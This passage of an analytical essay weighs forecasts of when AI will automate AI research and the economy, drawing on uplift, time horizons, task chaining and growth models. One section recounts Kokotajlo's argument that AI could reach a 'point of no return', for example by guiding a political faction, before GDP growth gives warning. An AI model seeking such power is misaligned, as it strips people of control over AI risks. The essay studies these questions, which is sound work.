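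Suppose AI can now do five-hour tasks and needs to reach tasks that take 125 working years of 2,000 hours each. That requires nearly 16 doublings of task length. If each doubling takes five months, the total is about six and a half years. If the first takes five months and each one after that is 10% quicker, the total is under three and a half years. The gap is larger in the actual model, where doublings depend on effective compute and take longer once compute growth slows. Kwa found that changing this speed-up alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

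The other settings also affect the date. With steady doubling, a member of the project got 2035 and a reader got 2042. Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the question.

AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved quickly when new data came in. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the reason was faster measured growth, which led Kokotajlo to cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that judgement alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

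### A date from two points

As an alternative, Kwa uses uplift directly. He starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at the start of 2026, AI was as useful to a leading company as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. That corresponds to an automated share of 37.5%. He then supposes the share was at most 20% a year earlier.

On the logit scale, 20% is −1.39 and 37.5% is −0.51, so the share rose by 0.88 logits in a year. The target of 95% is at 2.94, another 3.46 logits away. At the same yearly pace, AI research would reach 95% automation in 3.9 years (3.46/0.88), at the end of 2029. Since 20% was an upper limit, the true pace could be faster and the date earlier.

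Kwa himself draws a weaker conclusion, that 95% automation should arrive before about 2045. His curve relates automation to capability rather than to time. He equates the 0.88 logits with an 8-fold rise in the time horizon, or a 45-fold rise in effective compute. At that rate, 95% automation corresponds to a time horizon of 14 years, well short of the 125 years in the AI Futures Model, and requires about 3 million times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's own model, reaching that level would take about six years. If growth averaged only 2.2-fold a year, it would take 19 years, until 2045.

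The argument mainly counts against the most distant forecasts. If AI gave little uplift before 2025 and a lot a year later, the automation curve must be fairly steep, which makes a very slow climb from here less likely.

Both starting figures were guesses, however, and the result is very sensitive to them. During the discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project corrected the figure of 1.6 to 1.8, explaining that the website had missed a last-minute change. That correction alone shortens the estimated time to 95% automation from 3.9 years to 2.7. Kwa put the plausible range of uplift at 1.4 to 2.5. The table gives the number of years to 95% automation from the start of 2026, assuming the yearly pace holds.

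| Automated share, start of 2025 | Uplift 1.4 in 2026 | Uplift 1.6 | Uplift 1.8 | Uplift 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 30% | Never | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

With an uplift of 1.6, raising the first year's share from 10% to 30% lengthens the wait from two years to ten. Those shares correspond to uplifts of 1.11 and 1.43, which are hard to tell apart without a large trial. In the bottom left cell, the share falls slightly over the year, so the line never reaches 95%.

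Two points also cannot show whether the line is straight, because any two points fit a logistic curve perfectly and many other curves just as well. Kwa acknowledges the separate problem of whether a logistic curve can be trusted near its top. For him, the remaining uncertainty is whether later tasks will be about as easy to automate as the early ones.

### Whether uplift narrows the forecast

Kwa claimed that rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter forecasts than time horizons. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or the trend it follows, including whether the logistic curve is the right shape. They thought uplift estimates might give forecasts as good as those from time horizons, or slightly better, but found "much tighter" hard to believe.

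Kwa answered that the AI Futures Model had the same problem. It also assumes a logistic curve for coding automation, and the automated share of coding is no easier to measure than uplift, so a more complicated formula doesn't remove the uncertainty. He agreed that "we really do need better data", and he and the project member both thought uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

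Another reader objected that a narrower forecast isn't necessarily better. The reader argued that a model should keep the wide uncertainty that comes with time horizons if nobody has yet collected the uplift data. Kwa replied that his range for uplift was a guess, but so were the 125-year threshold and the assumption that each doubling is 10% faster. He also saw no reason to widen a model's output just because its author's overall view is less certain.

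Kwa is right that uplift measures useful work directly, whereas someone using time horizons has to guess how the length of test tasks relates to useful work. But his range of dates is narrow because he assumed narrow ranges for *v* and the current automated share, and he had no measurement of either. So the reader's objection applies to the February forecast but not to the method.

The usual remedy would be to test the model on past data. Kwa says this is probably not feasible, because machines did very little AI research before 2025 and the model mainly describes automation. He suggests collecting new data instead by repeating uplift trials over time, comparing older AI models with newer ones on the same work, and counting how many tasks become automated each year.

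More data may not quickly narrow the range of forecast dates. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of observations should reduce its uncertainty, the forecasters said they expected so on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If progress looked slower than expected, the probability would spread over many later years.

### New data in 2026

Kwa hoped to have hard evidence on uplift by the second or third quarter of 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made coding uplift their favourite basis for forecasting the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. This is Kwa's logistic curve in another form, because uplift minus 1 equals *f*/(1 − *f*), whose logarithm is the logit of *f*.

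Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be a year later. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be 21 months later. An error in the doubling time can therefore shift the date more than a large error in current uplift.

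The growth rate was the harder of the two to estimate. The AI Futures Project relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported their own coding uplift. The reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first value was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

The project found that uplift, time horizons and AI company revenue all gave similar dates, and this made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

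*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a more direct investigation that followed in the autumn, an 11-week study in which a METR team reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

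This was not the uplift trial that Kwa had hoped for. It measured how fast AI models were improving, and getting from there to researchers' uplift takes further assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through them:

1. Computing power also drives AI progress, and AI has not sped up its growth. For overall progress to double, algorithms must therefore improve about two to three times as fast as before.
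2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is an uplift of 10.

Under Kwa's formula, an uplift of 10 corresponds to 90% automation. His two-point line would have reached only about 55% by November 2026. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in informal surveys, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, but self-reports can be unreliable.

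Kwa's equation gives a wide range of answers when applied to METR's results. If labour has the largest effect he allows (α = 0.35) and AI caused all of the acceleration, a 1.1-fold acceleration implies that machines do about 35% of AI research, and a 2.9-fold acceleration implies 98%. The low figure is below his February forecast for late 2026, while the high one would mean that 99% automation has nearly been reached. METR's central estimate clearly favours a near date, but the uncertainty around it covers nearly the whole automation curve.

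The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts substantially in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

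They also kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, which gave a median of February 2027. When they required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May as well, the date moved later, because the growth between the two months was slower than in most runs. Simple extrapolations of other trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

A result that was very unlikely under a model is good evidence that something in the model was wrong, but how to correct it is less clear. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match the surprising result assumes that the model was right except for its parameter values. Their new dates also depend heavily on one estimate from one company. If the true acceleration were close to 1.1, they would have to undo much of the revision.

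### From AI research to other work

Automating AI research would not by itself automate the economy. People who expect a near date in other fields argue that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that can do most other work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Some models make this step with the same kind of inference that Kwa uses. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes one by Tom Davidson, which estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's original settings put this endpoint, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model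 from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

Revenue can also point to a near date. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Erdil also extrapolated revenue but got a date in the 2040s, because he assumed that growth would slow as it did for the internet. The AI Futures Project accepts that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but thinks AI could be an exception because it can in principle do every kind of work.

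That reply works better for office jobs than for the care work and building trades on Jones and Tonetti's list. Software can spread to millions of computers within days, but robots need factories, materials and energy. The project's model leaves out the automation of hardware production, so its forecasters adjust for it by judgement. They expect hardware automation to have a longer lead time than software, though they think a year might be enough for it to make a substantial difference. They also call the model's step from skill at AI research to skill at other cognitive work "very rough".

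## The view that weak early effects fit both a near and a distant date

Jones and Tonetti take ordinary growth as a sign that full automation is distant, and Kwa takes the uplift in AI research as a sign that it is near. Both inferences depend on a stable relationship between the share of work that machines can do and the output they add. Some economists think this relationship is weak at first and strong later. If so, machines might be able to do half or more of the tasks in a job before output changes much, and small early effects would be normal whether machines take over the rest in three years or in thirty. The models behind this view describe the full automation of a single job or production process. Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, have had a related argument about the whole world economy.

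### Learning from one task to the next

In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell starts from the fact that employers usually hire people for bundles of tasks instead of buying each task separately. One possible reason is that doing a task makes a worker better at related ones. Trammell calls a group of tasks with strong learning effects between them a workflow. Workers keep some of its tasks for practice until machines can do them all, and the firm can then automate the whole workflow.

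Suppose the programmer in Trammell's example needs four hours to write a program and four to debug it, and an AI can write it almost instantly. The time saved depends on how quickly the programmer can debug code they didn't write.

| Speed at debugging the AI's code, compared with one's own | Hours needed once AI can code | Hours saved by automating coding | Further hours saved by automating debugging |
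|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 25% | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In the bottom row, debugging the AI's code would take 16 hours, so the programmer ignores the AI and writes the program by hand.

The top row shows Amdahl's law, and output is convex even there. Automating the coding doubles output per hour, and also automating the debugging makes it unlimited. Trammell's mechanism differs because the hours saved are also uneven, with most or all coming from the second task.

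In the table, the programmer writes either all of the code or none of it, whereas Trammell expects workers to keep only some of the tasks that machines could do. If an hour of coding were enough to learn how the program works, the programmer could write a quarter of it, leave the rest to the AI and finish in five hours instead of eight. Early automation therefore saves time unless workers need a lot of practice.

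Learning effects can also mean that automation is further along than an uplift figure suggests but moving more slowly. Kwa's two-point estimate uses an automated share of 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which correspond to uplifts of 1.25 and 1.6. If people instead always did their remaining tasks at half speed once they stopped doing the others, the same uplifts would mean that machines could do 60% of the work in the first year and 69% in the second. Those shares look much closer to full automation, but the rise over the year is only 0.38 logits instead of 0.88. At that pace, 95% would be 5.6 years away, compared with 3.9 in Kwa's version.

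Trammell expects even larger gains from automating many jobs at once, if machines learn from experience as people do. If a machine can do a wider range of tasks than any one person, it could apply what it learned in one job to another, so automating two jobs would add more than twice as much as automating one. The commentary on Marginal Revolution presents all this as a reason to expect AI-driven growth to take off much more slowly than the power of the models suggests, and then perhaps all at once. Trammell's result cannot be used to tell when that would happen.

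### An experiment with programmers

Trammell cites an experiment in support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

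The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the two-minute figure may understate the time saved.

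Trammell wrote that the experiment found basically what he had described. The lower debugging scores do fit his theory, but the time saving was small because some AI users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant, not because they lost time debugging unfamiliar code. The result also depended on the tasks. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, and the clear difference in speed disappeared.

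Trammell's example depends on how fast people debug at work, which the quiz did not measure. As a very rough guide, if speed were proportional to quiz score, the AI users would debug at about 75% of normal speed (50/67). At that speed, automating the coding still saves 2.7 of the eight hours (second row of the table).

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Two others, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, but if other workers can get most of the learning in a few extra minutes, partial automation should save time after all. Shen and Tamkin expect more loss of skill with AI agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant. But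 agents can often debug as well, so the lost skill is less of an obstacle.

### Chains of AI steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, get a similar pattern from the cost of checking AI's work. They model production as a fixed sequence of steps, their word for tasks, all of which are essential. A worker can do a step by hand, or can have AI attempt it and check the output, repeating this until the output is right. AI can also do several steps in a row, which they call an AI chain, and the worker then checks only the last output. If prompting and checking at the final step *r* takes time *t*ᵣ, and AI succeeds at each step *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, a chain that starts at step ℓ takes the worker an expected

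$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt needs only one check. This can make it worth giving AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, taking the units as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's output | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

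If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the whole process takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the process takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The second step goes to AI even though checking it on its own would take nearly 12 minutes, because doing it by hand would break the chain and leave the worker with the 25-minute first step.

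The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI can do two steps fairly well and two badly. When they alternate, no chain is worth forming, so the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. When the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. The number of tasks that AI can do is the same in both cases.

To show what happens as AI improves, Demirer and colleagues use a two-step process that takes 14 minutes by hand. AI's success rate is α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one, where α is AI's general quality.

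| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | One chain of both steps | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | One chain of both steps | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The switch to a chain comes at a quality of about 0.92. The two arrangements take equally long at that point, so switching doesn't itself raise output. But another percentage point of quality saves the worker more than a minute just above the threshold, compared with about three seconds just below it. Demirer and colleagues compare this to the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology raises productivity only once firms have reorganised around it.

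An observer can't tell from an uplift of 1.3 in this process how close the threshold is. Even with the whole table, they would need to know how fast AI quality is rising to estimate the date, and the model takes that rate as given. National data don't help either. Demirer and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an economy of such firms behaves like a standard model in which every task has the same elasticity of substitution, and that aggregate data can't reveal how firms arrange work internally. National output could also rise smoothly while individual processes change abruptly, if firms reach their thresholds in different years.

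### Tests of the chaining model

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions about where people use AI. Their main dataset combines 872 occupations from O\*NET with records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which show which tasks people give to AI. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model order them. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. For those, they had to take the data on AI use from the most similar O\*NET tasks.

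The first prediction is that the steps AI performs come in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but most runs were only one step long.

The second is that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did an adjacent one. Controlling for the occupational group or the type of activity reduced this difference to 4 to 6 points. With these controls, AI use two steps away made no clear difference, as expected under the model when chains are short.

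The third prediction, which bears most directly on early data, is that if two processes have the same share of steps suited to AI, the one where those steps are more scattered should use AI less. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation rise in scattering was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps AI did. In the occupations, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the order of tasks was too uncertain in the occupational data to show the effect. That is plausible, but the business data also have a weakness, because the matching marked only 4% of steps as done by AI.

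The researchers stress that these are correlations. Neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways that the controls miss. The tests also concern where people use AI, not how much they produce. None of them shows that gains accelerate once a chain becomes possible, which is the part of the model that would reconcile weak early effects with a near date.

### Whether the economy would give warning

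AI researchers had a version of this debate before any of these models existed. In 2018, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and growth that fast would be an obvious warning before AI's most dramatic effects. He argued mainly that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. His prediction has some historical support, since AI Impacts, a research group, found that in the past 5,000 years world output has never doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave himself about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

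Kokotajlo's 2020 reply, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, dealt with a different event, the "point of no return" at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Kokotajlo argued that this point could come years before growth speeds up. Advances in AI would cause both, but the two might require different abilities and take different lengths of time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, yet it could guide a political faction. Speeding up the world economy may also require new products, factories and robots, all of which take years to build. His historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its old trend, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against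 relying heavily on this comparison.

One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come before any disaster. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up the economy might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that AI capable of that could probably also do something dangerous. Another objection is that a lack of major commercial uses is evidence against a near date. In response, he concedes that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better indicator than GDP. AI companies' revenue, a similar indicator, has since grown far faster than US productivity.

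*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that AI's contribution can grow quickly for years while it is still too small to affect total output, which is how such a gap can persist. A reply, apparently by Christiano, considers the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, it is about 1% of human output four years before the two are equal. Ignoring other growth, it adds roughly 2 percentage points to economic growth in the first of those years, then 7, 20 and 50, and total output doubles in the fifth year. With ordinary human growth included, total output also just doubles over the first four years, so tripling is about the dividing line for Christiano's prediction. If AI output grew tenfold a year, it would add about 1, 9 and 82 points in the last three years before equality, leaving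 much less time to notice its effect.

The reply raises the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by GDP, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of the increase in cases close to the line between fast and slow. The main reason to expect a slower takeoff is that people and AI are more productive together than separately, so AI should raise output noticeably while people still do much of the work. Trammell's result points toward a faster one. If partial automation adds little because workers need to stay familiar with the whole job, AI's contribution would arrive late and GDP would give less warning. The reply accepts that full automation could have large advantages over partial automation, but treats some benefit from combining people and AI as fairly certain.

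Kokotajlo's argument about delays matters more for estimating the date of full automation than his argument about political power. If new systems take several years to spread, machines could be able to do every task while the economy is still growing at 3%. But a long delay is equally possible when machines are nowhere near that capable, and GDP would look the same.

### What would count against the view

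Convexity explains why early gains might be small, but it doesn't show that machines will soon be able to do the later tasks. Someone who wants to believe in a near date can also use it to explain away any disappointing figure, by saying that a field with no gains hasn't finished automating its workflows and that a field with modest gains has finished only a few.

Learning effects don't guarantee fast progress in automation either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve using data from the tasks they do, including data that carries over from one task to another. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, each further advance takes several times as long as the one before, and people keep a long tail of tasks. Stronger learning across tasks raises the level of automation once but doesn't change its long-run speed, so full automation can still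 be very distant in this model.

Researchers could test the view's predictions within individual workplaces by randomly assigning programmers to four groups: AI for coding, AI for debugging, AI for both, and no AI. They would need to compare hours saved rather than output, because output is convex under Amdahl's law even if tasks are independent. If tasks are independent, using AI for both should save roughly the sum of the hours saved by using it for each alone. Trammell's theory predicts clearly greater savings. The trial should run for months, since people who already know a program well may take that long to lose touch with it.

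To test the chaining model, researchers could compare similar processes in which AI can do the same share of the steps. Firms should gain more where those steps are next to each other, and gains should speed up when AI becomes able to do a step that had separated two runs of steps it could already do. Researchers would have to name that step in advance, because in hindsight they could find one in almost any process that had suddenly improved.

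Coding at AI companies is an obvious place to look. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, much faster than in Kokotajlo's August forecast. This could be because AI connected the last steps of a workflow, because the survey method changed, or because the growth follows a smooth curve that is steeper than forecasters assumed. A clearer test would be a process in which AI can already do every step and the final check. If it still took as many human hours as before, the delay would have to come from slow adoption or uncounted tasks rather than lost practice or time spent checking.

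## Does early automation show how hard the remaining tasks are?

Firms first automate the tasks that machines can do easily and cheaply. Data on automation up to any date therefore cover the easier tasks, but the date of full automation depends on the hardest ones, which no machine has yet done.

Let *c*(*t*) be the capability of machines at time *t*, and let *F*(*c*) be the fraction of tasks that machines of capability *c* can do. The automated share is then

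$$f(t) = F(c(t))$$

Data up to today cover *F* only up to today's level of capability. Beyond that point, *F* could rise steeply, rise slowly or stop rising, and all of these shapes fit the data equally well.

Under Kwa's logistic curve, going from 80% to 99% automation takes exactly as much progress as going from 1% to 20%, because the curve is symmetric about its midpoint. Early data can show how much progress it took to go from 1% to 20%, but not whether going from 80% to 99% will take the same amount.

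The problem would be milder if firms automated tasks in an order unrelated to difficulty, because the early tasks would then be a fair sample. This is partly the case, since a firm may automate a fairly hard task early because it employs many highly paid people to do it. But firms can't automate tasks that machines can't do, so the hardest tasks are always missing from the sample.

### Two curves through the same points

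Suppose machines do 20% of the work in some field in one year and 37.5% the next, the figures Kwa used for AI research. A logistic curve that rises to 100% fits both points. So does one that levels off at 80% because machines never learn to do the last fifth of the tasks. Both have the form

$$f(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

where *K* is the ceiling. With *K* = 1, the fit gives *a* = −1.39 and *b* = 0.88. With *K* = 0.8, it gives *a* = −1.10 and *b* = 0.97.

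| Year | Share, no ceiling | Share, 80% ceiling | Uplift, no ceiling | Uplift, 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.4% | 8.9% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 59% | 56% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 78% | 69% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 89% | 75% | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 95% | 78% | 21 | 4.6 |

By year 5, uplift has reached 21 in the scenario without a ceiling, while it can never exceed 5 in the scenario with one. But in year 2, when machines already do more than half the work, the automated shares in the two scenarios differ by only three percentage points. Kwa's plausible range for uplift at the start of 2026, from 1.4 to 2.5, corresponds to automated shares from 29% to 60%. An error that large would hide the difference between the curves until year 4 or later.

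The table also forces both curves through exactly the same two points, which makes them easier to tell apart than they would be in practice. Real readings contain errors, so an analyst could shift the capped curve a little to fit all of them. With *a* = −1.12 and *b* = 1.04, it passes through 8.3%, 19.7%, 38.4% and 57.8% in the first four rows, all within 1.2 percentage points of the curve without a ceiling.

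A higher ceiling is even harder to detect. A curve that levels off at 95% is at 76% in year 3, compared with 78% for the curve that rises to 100%. Yet a 95% ceiling limits uplift to a factor of 20, while full automation removes the limit.

Early readings are much more useful for forecasting nearer milestones. The curves in the table reach 50% within a month of each other, so the ceiling hardly affects a forecast of when machines will do half of the work. Each reading also rules out every ceiling below it. Early readings don't constrain a forecast of 99% automation in this way, and different assumptions about the last fifth of tasks can move that forecast from a few years away to never.

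### The same problem in forecasts of growth

Jones and Tonetti face this problem when they simulate the whole economy. They choose the shape of their automation curve to match capital's share of income and the automated share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. They put the automated share at 81% in 2023, so history gives them no information about the last 19% of tasks. They handle this by running each forecast with three different endings:

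- machines become able to do every task at a finite date;
- the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it;
- about 3% of tasks need people forever.

In the version based on private business since 1950, these endings lead to very different economies. With full automation, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If human tasks dwindle without disappearing, capital's share stays at about 36% while growth slowly rises. If 3% of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero, and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks.

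Nevertheless, the paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", with growth speeding up in all three cases. The simulation contains no recessions or measurement error, so even perfect statistics would not help. An economist who saw growth rising in 2070 could tell that automation was advancing, but not whether it would ever finish. The permanent human tasks visibly hold the economy back only once machines have taken over nearly everything else.

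The 75 years depend on that version's slow pace. When Jones and Tonetti instead assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the outcomes diverge before 2060. We can already test that faster pace against national accounts, because it implies initial growth of 4.2% a year and income per person about 40% above its old trend by 2030. Growth close to 2% is evidence against that pace, but has no bearing on whether machines will ever take over the last 3% of tasks.

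### How much harder the last tasks might be

The data don't cover the hardest tasks, so forecasters have to rely on theory and judgement. If task complexity has no upper limit, the date of 99% automation depends on how quickly tasks become rarer at high levels of complexity.

The share of tasks that machines already do doesn't show how much more effective compute they need to take over the rest. As an invented example, suppose that machines do 80% of the tasks in a field and that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets them take over half of whatever is left. Getting from 80% to 99% then takes 4.3 tenfold increases, or about four years if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes for early 2026. If each tenfold increase lets them take over only a tenth of what is left, getting to 99% takes 28 tenfold increases, or about 26 years at the same pace, and effective compute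 could hardly grow that fast for that long.

Davidson and Kwa have both estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate the remaining tasks, but neither had measured it. In 2023 Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times more. Kwa's assumptions for AI research imply between 8,000 and 80 billion times more to go from 20% to 99%, and the middle of his range implies 25 million times more.

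These figures are closer together when converted to years. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.6 years and an 80-billion-fold increase takes just under ten. If it grows 2.2-fold a year, the same increases take 12 and 32 years. Uncertainty about the hardest tasks therefore matters much more if progress slows.

Because of METR's study of Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks that AI research is closer to full automation than he had believed, and is approaching it faster. He argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But he still considers it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. Smooth progress through the early tasks doesn't settle this, since we would see it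 whether or not an obstacle lies ahead.

Two economic models give reasons to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. In *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines learn from data on the tasks they do, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law in time if capital is fixed. For example, if that share is proportional to 1/*t* and reaches 10% after ten years, it reaches 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000. On Kwa's logistic curve, by contrast, each tenfold reduction near full automation takes about the same time, which is less than three years at the pace in the table of curves.

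Automation can still be fast at first in that model. If data from one group of tasks mostly improves machines at those same tasks, a core of tasks with plenty of data is automated quickly, while automation in the rest of the economy is delayed until useful data reaches it. Coding could be such a core, and its rapid automation would then be a poor guide to how soon other work will be automated.

In the model, people keep the last tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines, even though machines are able to do the work. The slow finish therefore delays when full automation becomes profitable, not when it becomes possible. Once firms in the model can keep investing in more capital, however, growth becomes explosive within a finite time, though workers' wages stagnate in the long run.

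*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* also identifies cost as the limit on automation. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Near-perfect accuracy may cost many times more than good accuracy, so a firm often does best to buy a good system and pay people to handle what it gets wrong.

A firm spends $100,000 a year in wages on a hypothetical task. An AI system that does half of the task costs $1,000 a year, and each further halving of the remaining human work quadruples the system's cost.

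| Share done by AI | Wages still paid | Cost of AI | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 | $50,100 |
| 75% | $25,000 | $4,000 | $29,000 | $25,400 |
| 87.5% | $12,500 | $16,000 | $28,500 | $14,100 |
| 93.8% | $6,250 | $64,000 | $70,250 | $12,650 |
| 96.9% | $3,125 | $256,000 | $259,125 | $28,725 |

Of these options, 87.5% is best for a firm on its own, because further accuracy would cost more than it is worth. An observer might mistake that figure for the limit of what machines can do. If ten firms share the cost, the best option rises to 93.8%.

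The paper finds the same pattern with real data on 420 tasks that involve computer vision. For firms acting alone, automation would save money on work that accounts for about 11% of the wages spent on those tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When the whole economy shares a system, firms that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the task. The shared case is probably the better guide to general-purpose AI models, although the calibration covers only computer vision. The finding that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run is a good reason to expect people to keep some work, but it is weak evidence about whether machines will be able to do that work.

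### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Researchers can have AI attempt the hard tasks that are missing from early automation data and see how badly it fails. This requires a measure of difficulty that they can apply in advance, and the most common one is how long a task takes a person. The more steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, the further long tasks may be behind short ones today.

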